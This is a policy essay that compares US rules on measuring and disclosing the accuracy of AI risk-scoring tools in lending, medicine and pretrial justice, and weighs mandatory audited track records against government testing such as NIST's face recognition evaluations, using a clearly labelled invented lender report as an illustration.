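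The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes the best-known accuracy duty in US lending, but the duty covers data, not predictions. Credit bureaus must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information they report about a person. If a bureau's file on a loan applicant lists a bankruptcy that belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can dispute the entry, and can sue if the bureau's procedures were unreasonable. But the Act gives the applicant no remedy if the file is right and the score built from it implies a 2% chance of default for people who default 10% of the time.

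When consumers ask for their credit score, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the credit bureau to also give them the range of possible scores, the main factors that lowered theirs and the date the score was created. The Act doesn't require the bureau to disclose how often people with that score default.

Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on discrimination in lending, requires lenders to test some credit-scoring systems. A creditor may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only in a system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound". The creditor must validate the system with accepted statistical methods, then revalidate it periodically and adjust it to maintain its predictive ability. The regulation does not specify a measure of predictive ability or how often to revalidate, and nobody has to publish the results. A lender can avoid the requirement by leaving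 age out of the model.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) sets the most formal test. It regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy a large share of US mortgages from lenders and require credit scores on many of them. A 2018 law required the FHFA to set out how the companies should validate those scores, which it did in a 2019 regulation. A score's developer applies to the companies, which test the score for accuracy, reliability and integrity and then assess how adopting it would affect the mortgage market. The FHFA then approves or rejects their decision.

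A score is accurate under this regulation if it reflects borrowers' propensity to repay and lets users rank them by risk. The regulation therefore mainly tests ranking, which Standard & Poor's wanted the SEC to emphasize for ratings. That focus is less of a limitation here, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have their own default data and can work out how often borrowers in each score band default. In October 2022 the FHFA announced that two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, had passed, and in July 2025 its director said lenders could start using VantageScore 4.0.

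Under the FHFA's procedure, the buyers of the mortgages hold the loan records and run the tests, so the developer doesn't test its own work. This answers providers' frequent objection that nobody else has the data to check them. But the tests use past loans, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the accuracy figures or to repeat the tests on a fixed schedule.

### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device before it goes on sale. Its public list of more than 1,000 authorized AI devices gives each device's name, maker, decision date and medical specialty, but not its accuracy.

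Readers who want performance figures have to look up the documents for each device. Most AI medical devices enter the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The maker can file either a summary for publication, which includes test results, or a statement promising to give the safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. The FDA therefore publishes performance figures for only some devices. Those figures come from validation studies, and makers largely choose the measures, although FDA reviewers can ask for more.

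Once a medical device is on the market, its maker must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, generally within 30 days of learning about them. The FDA puts the reports in a searchable database. The reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody reports the cases in which the device was right or how many patients it assessed. Many errors would also go unreported. If a sepsis model fails to flag a patient, the software has not crashed and the patient was already ill, so the staff may never suspect an error.

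The FDA can order a follow-up study for some types of device. In January 2025 it published draft guidance recommending that makers of AI devices plan how they will monitor performance after sale, and in September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure that performance. Neither the guidance nor the request for comments created a general duty to report accuracy in real use.

In 2016 Congress excluded from FDA oversight certain software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations. Hospitals also run many risk scores inside their electronic health records. The main federal disclosure rule for those tools came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which oversees the certification of health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians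 used certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

ONC's rule, known as HTI-1, took effect for these tools in January 2025. A developer that supplied a predictive tool as part of its certified software had to give users 31 facts about it, often called a model card. They included who paid for the tool, which patients it was for and what data its developer trained it on. The rule text in *Decision support interventions* (2024), ONC's guide to certification, shows that developers could mark 11 of the 31 as unavailable. Those 11 included most of the evidence about performance:

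| Fact about performance | Could the developer mark it "not available"? |
|---|---|
| Validity and fairness in test data from the same source as the training data | No |
| Validity and fairness in data from a different source | Yes |
| Studies of whether the tool reduced deaths, illness or time in hospital | Yes |
| How, and how often, the developer monitors validity and fairness | No |
| Validity and fairness in local data | Yes |

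The only performance results that HTI-1 required from every developer were on data resembling what the model had already learned from, which is the easiest test to pass. A hospital could read a full description of the monitoring process without seeing any results from it. The rule also did not specify how to measure validity, so one developer could report an AUC and another a sensitivity. Only a limited set of users identified by the hospital could open the model card, and the rule did not require anyone outside the company to recompute the figures.

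The rule did let hospitals edit and add to the model card, so a hospital that tested a sepsis score on its own patients could record the result next to the developer's. A committee choosing between two tools could also see which developer had left the external results blank.

ONC has now withdrawn the requirement. Its proposal *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (HTI-5) would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and the whole model card. The law firm Reed Smith reported that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In a February letter about the plan, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model card to a nutrition label.

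ONC finalized HTI-5 in October 2026, keeping 20 of the criteria it had planned to remove but dropping the model card. Under the rule, developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep the facts about them up to date, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The old duties apply until the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, a date given in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

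ONC's main reason for the change was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts this but points out that a large majority of the public comments opposed the change, some because the cards were meant for the hospital staff who buy and oversee software. These staff need the information a few times a year, so low bedside use is weak evidence that it had no value. ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against unfair treatment, but many of the affected tools are outside FDA review. The agency's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

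Hospitals can still require the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has much less power over its supplier.

A separate Medicare program shows that a government agency can measure AI in real use when it is the customer. WISeR, a pilot in six states, uses AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. The approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests, which means the clinicians overturned more than half of the AI's refusals. In the pilot's first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved without announcing it.

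These figures compare the AI with human reviewers, who can also be wrong, and do not show what happened to the patients. Medicare still learned something important from them about how the system performed. No rule required Medicare to publish them, and the public learned of them only because an outside group sued.

### Security

The nearest US equivalent to a mandatory public track record is in pretrial justice, where many courts use a risk score to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. California's SB 36 of 2019 requires the local agencies that produce these scores to validate their tools at least every three years. They must use scientifically accepted methods to measure how well the tool predicts missed court dates and new offenses, and to check it for bias by gender, race and ethnicity. They must also publish the validation studies and the tool's factors and weights.

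SB 36 therefore requires both measurement against outcomes and publication, which almost no other rule described here does. However, agencies can choose their own statistics, and two counties may use different definitions of a new offense when they calculate an AUC. Three years between validations is also a long time if the population of defendants changes. The state's Judicial Council helps publish information about the tools, but no independent auditor has to check a study against court records.

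Kentucky law defines a pretrial risk assessment as a research-based, validated tool but does not specify how often it must be validated. A 2019 Idaho law lets the public inspect the records used to build and validate a pretrial tool, and the builder cannot withhold them as trade secrets. This allows outsiders to check the tool's accuracy but does not require anyone to do so.

Kentucky also has one of the largest published validation reports. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Safety Assessment*, studied about 164,000 cases from 2013 and 2014. The Public Safety Assessment is a points system, not machine learning. It uses nine facts, such as age, pending charges and earlier missed court dates, to place defendants on one six-point scale for missing court and another for new arrests, and it separately flags a raised risk of violence. The researchers found these AUCs:

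| Outcome before trial | AUC |
|---|---|
| Missed court date | 0.65 |
| New arrest | 0.65 |
| New arrest for a violent offense | 0.66 |

These figures are better than chance but below the 0.72 of the invented lending systems. The study was still a useful disclosure, since a judge who had seen only the word "validated" might have assumed that the tool predicted much better. The foundation that developed the tool also funded the study. SB 36 does not prevent this conflict of interest in California's own studies.

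The main instruction for federal agencies is an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which gave them one year to start testing "high-impact" AI before use and monitoring it afterwards, or stop using it. The category includes many law enforcement systems that assess the risk individuals pose. Agencies do not have to publish the accuracy figures, and the memorandum excludes national security systems, so it does not cover much of the AI that security services use. The government runs accuracy tests for face recognition software, but developers enter them voluntarily.

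### Colorado and the other state AI laws

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It covered decisions about loans, health care, insurance, jobs and housing. Deployers would have had to write impact assessments that included the metrics they used to evaluate a system's performance, and developers would have had to document how they evaluated it. The attorney general, but not the public, could have demanded these documents.

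The law never took effect in that form. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers will have to tell people when they use such a system for an important decision, explain unfavorable results and offer human review. The new law drops the impact assessments, along with the requirement to record performance metrics. It gives someone refused a loan no way to find out how often the system is wrong.

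Other states have concentrated on different subjects. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) surveys new laws in New York, California, Connecticut and elsewhere, which cover subjects such as safety plans for the most advanced models, reports of serious incidents, summaries of training data and labels for AI-generated content. The survey describes no duty to report how often a system's risk judgments turn out right.

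### Claims that companies make voluntarily

A company with no duty to publish accuracy figures can still face legal action for publishing false ones. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said the detector was 53% accurate in tests on general writing. Under the settlement, Workado must have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claims.

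Texas went further in a 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. If the company uses such figures in its marketing, it must now explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate them. This is close to what a general reporting rule would require, but it binds only one company, and only if that company advertises a figure.

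Pao and colleagues describe a case that suggests why a standard definition would help. Investors sued General Motors and its self-driving car company Cruise over claims about their vehicles. The court held that "fully driverless" was too vague to support the suit, but that "Level 4 autonomy" could support it because an industry standard defines the term. A lender that advertises "highly accurate" AI is similarly hard to challenge. If a regulator defined a 12-month default rate by risk grade, a lender that published a false rate would be much easier to hold to account.

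### The rules compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026, with "testing" standing for validation studies.

| Rule and status | Who measures | Measure | Who sees the result | Real use or testing | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15; from December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products | Provider | Provider's choice until standards arrive | Deployers; the public for many Annex III systems, but not police or border systems | Testing | Outside assessor for most medical devices and some biometrics; otherwise none |
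| EU AI Act, Article 72; same dates | Provider, with any data from deployers | Not fixed | Provider; authorities on demand | Real use | No routine audit |
| US bank guidance; replaced April 2026 | Bank | Bank's choice | Bank and its examiners | Both | Examiners may review |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act; in force | Credit bureau checks data, not predictions | None for predictions | Consumers see their own file and score | Neither, for predictions | None required; consumers can dispute and sue |
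| Regulation B; in force for scoring systems that use age | Creditor | Accepted statistical methods | Creditor and its regulators | Both | None required |
| FHFA credit score rule; in force | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Mainly ranking by risk | The two companies and the FHFA | Testing on past loans | FHFA reviews the decision |
| FDA authorization; in force | Device maker | Maker's choice, subject to FDA review | FDA; the public for many devices | Testing | FDA review before sale |
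| FDA incident reports; in force | Device maker and hospitals | Counts of harms and malfunctions, no error rate | Public | Real use | No routine audit |
| HTI-1 model card; ends December 28, 2026 | Software developer | "Validity" and "fairness", undefined | Selected users at the hospital | Testing; results from real use optional | None required |
| California SB 36 (2019) | Pretrial agency | Accepted scientific methods | Public | Real use, at least every three years | None required |
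| Federal memorandum on high-impact AI; deadline passed April 2026 | Federal agency | Agency's choice | Mainly the agency | Both | None required |
| Colorado AI law; replacement starts January 2027 | Nobody | None | Nobody | Neither | None |

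## The case for mandatory, audited track records

Supporters of mandatory track records argue that the market will not fill the gaps in current law, because buyers can rarely tell a good tool from a bad one and sellers have little reason to help them.

### Why the market does not supply the figures

A hospital or city that buys a risk tool cannot judge its quality at the time of purchase. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* argues that customers without experts of their own are "buying the tool on faith". Toronto's city government, one such customer, used an AI tool to predict when a public beach would be safe for swimming. The developer claimed more than 90% accuracy, but on most of the days when the water was unsafe, beaches stayed open because of the tool's assessments. City officials had not checked the tool's performance over the summer.

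If unsafe days are rare, a tool can miss most of them and still be right on more than 90% of all days, so the developer's claim can be true even though the tool failed. A seller can therefore advertise an accurate percentage and leave out the failure that matters most to the buyer.

In medicine, the best-known case is a sepsis model that the health records company Epic released in 2017 and hundreds of hospitals adopted. *The urgent need for accountability in predictive AI* (Narayanan, 2023), a statement to US senators, reported that Epic had claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, while an independent evaluation found 0.63. One cause of the gap was that the model's inputs included whether a patient had received antibiotics. A doctor had already recognized the infection in these patients, but Epic still counted the model's predictions for them as successes.

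The 2021 evaluation by University of Michigan researchers also found that 88% of the model's alerts were false alarms. That figure is weaker evidence than the AUC, because even a good tool raises many false alarms when the condition is uncommon. The hospitals had records of which patients developed sepsis, but nobody required them to compare those records with the model's scores.

Patients did not choose the sepsis model, and loan applicants and defendants seldom know which system scored them. They cannot respond to a bad tool by taking their business elsewhere. The Dutch tax authorities began using an algorithm in 2013 to detect fraud in childcare benefits, kept using it for more than six years, and wrongly accused 30,000 parents. A yearly count of unfounded accusations might have exposed the problem sooner if someone other than the tax authorities had judged them.

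The first company to voluntarily publish its real results risks looking worse than its rivals, even if its product is the best on the market. For example, it might report an AUC of 0.66 from everyday use while its rivals advertise 0.80 from tests they chose themselves. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) give a broader reason for a mandate. They argue that the organizations that build and use decision systems act on the public's behalf but also have their own interests, such as saving money on design or avoiding blame. Even when a system is accurate, they expect the companies that use it to "selfishly resist any significant disclosure" unless the law requires it.

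The Epic case suggests that buyers are not suspicious enough to push good sellers to publish their track records voluntarily. According to Narayanan, the hospitals that adopted the model did not challenge the company's figures. If buyers assumed the worst about every seller that did not publish, good sellers might do so to set themselves apart.

### Proposals that come close

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that listed companies report serious AI failures on Form 8-K, the notice that companies file within four business days of an important event. Companies would also describe their AI risks and how they manage them in each annual report. The proposal builds on securities law and is modeled on a 2023 SEC rule on cyberattacks, which Strauss and colleagues credit with making reporting faster and more comparable. When they examined 7,856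 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025, they found almost nothing except commercial news, such as licensing deals and financial results. A shorter article, *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025), argues that AI needs a prospectus, the disclosure document that companies give to investors.

Securities law bases disclosure on what a reasonable investor would consider important, which is a poor test for risk judgments. A lender's model could misjudge thousands of applicants without a visible effect on profits, and police forces and many hospitals have no shareholders. Disclosure under securities law would also produce reports of failures, whereas a track record includes every judgment, right or wrong.

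Andrews (2026), in *The 1970 Law That Solves AI’s Legitimacy Crisis*, favors the Fair Credit Reporting Act as a model because it made credit bureaus answer for errors without making them reveal their scoring formulas. Andrews cites a 2017 case in which a plaintiff won $2.5 million, without having to prove malice, from a loan servicer that had ignored repeated notices of an error. Under this approach, AI companies would also have to investigate and correct errors that people reported.

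People can contest errors they recognize, such as a stranger's bankruptcy in their credit file. But a loan applicant cannot know that a stated default risk of 10% should have been 4%, and repaying the loan would not prove it, since nine out of ten people at 10% risk also repay. The error becomes visible only when someone compares many scores with their outcomes. Enforcing a duty of accuracy for predictions would therefore require something like a track record.

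Most advocates of disclosure start with independent audits. Consumer Reports (2023) asked the US government to require developers and deployers of high-risk AI to submit to outside testing against benchmarks that include accuracy. The Center for American Progress (2024), a think tank, wanted banks to review whether AI that flags suspicious transactions remains accurate, perhaps with outside reviewers. The NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, recommended federal guidelines for AI audits and better standard disclosures. Narayanan argued for ongoing outside evaluation of products in use and minimum performance levels for especially serious decisions. Existing audits have mostly tested for unfair treatment. According to Narayanan, audits of two leading hiring tools did not test whether the tools worked at all.

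Audit results are not always published. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 audit systems in fields such as food, medicine and finance. All 13 give auditors some access to confidential information, but only four require the results to be public in some form. One of the four, California's verification of greenhouse gas emissions, closely resembles an audited track record. Every company under the rule must undergo regular checks by accredited verifiers, who visit sites and examine the emissions data.

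Cofone and Strandburg come closest to a full mandate. They would require designers to calculate an "error profile", which shows how often a system wrongly flags or wrongly clears people, both overall and for each significant group. Deployers would have to obtain the profile and publish it with the method behind it, and regulators might ban those who could not produce one from using the system. However, they accept that designers will often have to estimate the errors from training or test data, so their rule could yield validation results instead of a track record. Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, ask for public results from both before and during use, with standardized tests so that customers can compare services. They also list the groups affected, the potential risks, the data and the system's robustness as items to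 report, but they do not name an accuracy measure or a time horizon.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the SEC's performance rules for rating agencies to AI. IR Impact's *Why companies and investors need AI performance scorings* (2026) calls for rating AI systems by risk class, much like credit ratings, but would not require providers to publish their systems' records. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) discusses the rating agencies mainly as a warning about unsupervised private regulators. In July 2026 the US administration was considering an AI watchdog that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but its task would be to vet the safety of leading models. The scheme described next therefore combines these partial proposals with the SEC's experience of Exhibit 1, the rating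 agencies' performance tables.

### A year's report from one lender

The form needs to include the information that GAO could not get from the rating agencies' early figures, such as which cases each agency counted and what happened to the rest. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes a similar list for medical predictions, including the patients, the outcome, the time horizon, the length of follow-up, discrimination, calibration and uncertainty.

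The entries below are for an invented bank that scores personal loan applications with an invented system, LoanCheck. LoanCheck estimates the probability of default and recommends refusal at 10% or more, and a loan officer makes the decision. The report covers applications from 2025, and the bank could not publish it until early 2027, after the last loans had run for a year.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
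| System and version | LoanCheck 4.1 throughout 2025; version 5.0 replaced it in March 2026 |
| Population | Everyone who applied to the bank for a personal loan in 2025 |
| Outcome and horizon | A payment 90 days late, or a loan written off, within 12 months of the start of the loan |
| Applications scored | 20,000 |
| Applicant withdrew before a decision | 1,500 |
| Bank refused | 6,500 |
| Bank approved, but applicant did not take the loan | 2,000 |
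| Loans made, outcome known | 9,600 |
| Loans made, outcome unresolved (bank sold the loan) | 400 |
| AUC in real use | 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.76) |
| AUC in the provider's validation study | 0.81 |
| Staff approved against a recommendation to refuse | 260 of 6,600 (3.9%) |
| Staff refused against a recommendation to approve | 160 of 11,900 (1.3%) |

The calibration table covers the 9,600 loans with a known outcome. Its last two rows give results by age group.

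| Stated probability of default | Loans | Average stated | Defaults expected | Defaults observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 4,400 | 1.0% | 44 | 44 | 1.0% |
| 2% to under 5% | 3,000 | 3.5% | 105 | 120 | 4.0% |
| 5% to under 10% | 2,000 | 7.0% | 140 | 180 | 9.0% |
| 10% or more | 200 | 14.0% | 28 | 20 | 10.0% |
| **All loans** | 9,600 | 3.3% | 317 | 364 | 3.8% |
| Borrowers under 30 | 2,400 | 4.0% | 96 | 144 | 6.0% |
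| Borrowers 30 and over | 7,200 | 3.1% | 221 | 220 | 3.1% |

A bank considering LoanCheck would first learn that the system ranks borrowers less accurately in practice than in the provider's own test. Part of that gap is probably harmless, because the bank already using it refused most of the riskiest applicants, and the remaining borrowers are more alike and so harder to rank. The more serious problem is that borrowers under 30 defaulted 50% more often than predicted, while those aged 30 and over defaulted almost exactly as often as predicted. The 48 excess defaults among the younger borrowers are far too many to be due to chance. The bank has been lending to young people on terms that understate their risk, and some of them have taken on debts they could not repay.

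Results by age are easy to report because lenders already know applicants' ages. US lenders generally may not ask personal-loan applicants about their race, so reporting results by race would require either estimating race statistically or changing the law.

A record of overrides shows how often staff reject a tool's advice and can help show whether they were right to. When critics questioned Toronto's beach tool, officials answered that a human always made the final decision, but they did not say how often anyone had overruled the tool. In the invented bank, loan officers followed LoanCheck in almost 98% of cases, so its errors largely became the bank's. The row for 10% or more consists entirely of loans that staff approved against its advice. These borrowers defaulted less often than LoanCheck predicted, which may mean that the loan officers knew something it did not, but with only 200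 loans, it may also be luck.

The counts also show the limits of the record. Only 48% of the applications have a known outcome. The overall default rate is 3.6% if none of the 400 borrowers with unresolved loans defaulted, and 7.6% if all of them did. The 6,500 refused applicants have no outcome. The report describes a system the bank no longer uses, because the bank has moved to version 5.0.

A hospital using a sepsis tool would also have to state on its form how often the tool scores each patient and how the hospital counts repeated scores, since the tool may score the same patient many times a day. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* also recommends tracing where each important input comes from and checking whether it is available at the moment of use. Requiring this information on the form might have exposed the antibiotics problem in Epic's model before hundreds of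 hospitals bought it.

The first version of the form does not have to be perfect. Graham recounts in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first produce standardized company reports, and that they left out railroads and banks. Congress strengthened the laws after later crises, with the support of investors and accountants who had come to rely on the data.

### Who sees the individual cases

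The public would see only the two tables. The regulator or auditor would also receive a file with one row for each of the 20,000 applications, giving the date, system version, stated probability, recommendation, loan officer's decision and outcome. Rating agencies publish their case-level files, but those mostly concern companies and bonds, while a lender's or hospital's file would describe private people. Cofone and Strandburg suggest intermediate arrangements, such as letting qualified researchers run only certain kinds of test.

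Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company tests it and the auditor checks the company's evidence. Indirect verification suits a track record because the bank already holds the outcomes. The auditor could recalculate every figure from the file, then trace a sample of rows back to the bank's loan accounts. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, which discusses New York's law on the most advanced AI models, Schwab argues that confidentiality agreements between a company and its assessors should never keep findings from the regulator.

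Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosing error rates would neither reveal trade secrets nor help people cheat, two objections companies often raise. An applicant cannot get a better score by learning that 6% of borrowers under 30 defaulted. Publishing the model's inputs and weights would be riskier, but a track record does not include them.

### Whether the duty falls on providers or deployers

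The provider knows which version was running, how it works and who else uses it. The deployer knows what happened to the borrowers or patients, and how often staff overruled the system. A rule that covered only one of them would let the other deny responsibility. Narayanan describes a case in which both did so. Hospitals decided who should get extra care using a tool from the health company Optum that predicted patients' future costs. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, the tool ranked them below equally sick white patients. The hospitals blamed Optum, and Optum answered that the tool had predicted costs accurately, as designed.

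*The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* puts the burden of proof on the seller. Cofone and Strandburg divide that burden, so that designers calculate the error rates and deployers publish them. For a track record, the calculation has to start with the deployer, which has the outcome data. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) would likewise have health systems supply data from real use, which researchers would collect in registries and regulators would use for oversight.

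Under a workable division of duties, every deployer would record outcomes and overrides in a standard format and send them to the provider and the regulator. The provider would combine all its customers' data and publish one report per version. Large deployers would also publish their own reports.

Small deployers should not have to publish an AUC, because their estimates would be too imprecise to be of much use. If a credit union had made 500 loans with LoanCheck and 20 had defaulted, an AUC of 0.73 would have a confidence interval from about 0.60 to 0.85, wide enough to include both weak and very good systems. Combining its loans with those of a hundred similar lenders would narrow that interval. But a combined report can hide a local failure, such as a sepsis model that works in most hospitals and fails in one with unusually old patients. The provider's file should therefore identify each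 deployer, so that the regulator can look for sites where results differ by more than chance would explain.

An organization that builds its own system would have both duties. A new system has no track record, so its provider would first publish clearly labeled validation results and replace them as outcomes arrive. If loan outcomes are measured at 12 months, the first report on a full year of applications would come about two years after launch. Sepsis usually develops within days, so a first report could come within months.

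## The case for other remedies

Many critics of mandatory track records accept that bad risk judgments do harm but favor other remedies. Some want government agencies to test the systems. Others would rely on lawsuits and contracts, stop giving the judgments official weight, or ban certain uses.

### Government testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already tests commercial and prototype face recognition software. The program, outlined in NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, gives federal agencies and police independent figures. On this model, an agency would also measure the accuracy of credit and medical systems, so nobody would have to trust a company's report on itself.

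A test has four steps:

1. The developer sends NIST its software. For the test on video, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) asks for the algorithm, a participation agreement and an encryption key, all through one online form.
2. NIST runs the software on photographs that developers never see. It does not look inside the algorithm, so the developer's trade secrets stay safe.
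3. NIST compares the software's answers with the true identities and counts the errors.
4. NIST publishes the results for each named algorithm.

Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, says in the talk *Face Recognition* that NIST's tests are free and open to developers worldwide, and that a result is not a certificate. Developers may enter the one-to-one test whenever they are ready, and NIST plans to keep it open indefinitely.

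The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and whoever runs the system sets the threshold at which a pair counts as a match. In the one-to-one test, which resembles a passport gate, the miss rate is the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above it. In the one-to-many test, which resembles a police search, NIST searches a gallery of known people with new photographs, some of people in the gallery and some of people who are not. The search test in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) used a gallery of about 350,000 people and 858,098 search photographs.

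By March 2026, developers had entered more than 350 algorithms in the one-to-one test. Biometric Update reported that the company Iris ID came 112th on border photographs. Its algorithm missed 1.08% of true matches at a threshold that allowed one false match per million comparisons. A gate using it at that threshold would turn away about 11 in 1,000 genuine travelers.

Searching a gallery is harder. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of 12 million faces would bring up about 12 wrong people, so search systems need a much stricter threshold. At a fixed false alarm rate, one NEC algorithm still missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). For his 2026 talk, Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. A full-profile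 photograph taken ten years after the portrait still brought him up first.

Vendors care about these results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm had achieved top performance in the one-to-many test. The same program also publishes unflattering figures. One algorithm's false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women, while another's varied by no more than a factor of three. The gallery contained about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the software more chances to mistake one for another. That could account for most of a threefold gap but very little of a 200-fold one. A police force choosing between the two algorithms would learn of this important difference from the published figures, without running any tests.

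The method works because NIST knows who is in each photograph before the test starts. The test sets still need some cleaning. When NIST (2021) removed pictures of tattoos, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls, every algorithm's miss rate fell. But once the answers are correct, they don't change, so NIST can reuse them to test the next algorithm.

When a bank scores a loan application, no one yet knows whether the applicant will repay. An agency could test lending models on old loans, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do with credit scores, but it would face problems that NIST avoids when it tests face recognition algorithms. Every face algorithm takes a photograph as input, whereas one lending model may use bank transactions and another may use job history, so the agency would need both kinds of data for its old loans. If a provider runs its model only on its own servers, the agency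 would have to send it the sealed test data, which would then no longer be secret. NIST also doesn't have to check calibration because, as it warns, similarity scores are not probabilities. Calibration matters a great deal for a lending model, and it can fail as soon as the economy changes.

Supporters of track records can also point out that laboratory tests differ from everyday use. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates mostly to excellent photographs of cooperative subjects, taken with an attendant present. Grother told his audience that a face search will always succeed if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, and the search image is unaltered and reasonably clear, though he made exceptions, including for twins. A detective with a blurred still from a shop camera rarely knows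 whether the suspect is in the gallery.

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition systems for five years, after finding that its system had generated thousands of false matches. How often such a system misidentifies shoppers depends on the store's cameras, the photographs on its watch list and the match threshold it sets. A track record would reflect all three factors, which a NIST test of the algorithm does not measure.

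Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, argue more broadly for official checks. They compared nine US auditing regimes and found that public bodies do more of the work where potential harm, uncertainty and the cost of verifying claims are high. In aviation, government agencies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government supervises the auditors. Stein and colleagues recommend direct public involvement in the most critical tests of advanced AI, which they think could take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU.

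The study examined who does the auditing in each industry, not which arrangement catches the most errors, so it is weak evidence that public audits work better. It also dealt with general-purpose AI models, where a handful of companies would need auditing, whereas thousands of lenders and hospitals use risk scores. An agency could test the products of a few dozen providers before sale, but it would still need deployers' outcome data to learn how the products performed afterwards.

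### Costs, lawsuits and contracts

The most detailed criticism of disclosure rules for AI is *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, including the law professor Daniel Ho. They ask whether companies can produce what a proposed rule demands and whether an agency can check it.

Federal guidelines ask developers of government systems to outline a project's potential impacts, which developers may have no reliable way to foresee. Other proposals would require developers to explain how a model reaches its predictions, although researchers disagree about how to measure whether a model is explainable. Such a requirement could also push developers toward a less accurate model because it is easier to explain.

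These examples do not count against a track record, which contains no forecasts or explanations. Guha and colleagues themselves suggest that measures of performance may be the most useful disclosures, because they can help a buyer choose a product and a doctor decide whether to follow a prediction. A bank already knows which of its borrowers defaulted. A hospital has a harder task, since someone must decide when each patient's sepsis began and match that time to the scores. But a hospital that cannot do this has no way to tell whether its sepsis alerts work.

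Their second question is harder for supporters to answer. Guha and colleagues use food labels as a warning. US agencies gave up random sampling of food products, and in 1994 GAO concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. AI expertise is also scarce in government, which attracted fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in 2022. Checking a track record takes less of that expertise than enforcing most AI rules would, because an accountant or a statistician can recalculate a default table from a lender's file. The work still needs staff, though, and the SEC was short of examiners in 2010, when it had only ten rating agencies to supervise.

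Officials may also struggle to decide which systems a rule covers. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish lists of their AI systems. At most half of the agencies known to use AI did so, and Customs and Border Protection left out its face scanning because it did not classify the technology as AI. When New York City considered regulating automated decisions, officials worried that the rules "would apply to every calculator and Excel document." A track-record rule could avoid this problem by defining its scope by the decision. For example, it could cover every score that a lender uses to approve or refuse personal loans, whether the score comes from a neural network or a spreadsheet.

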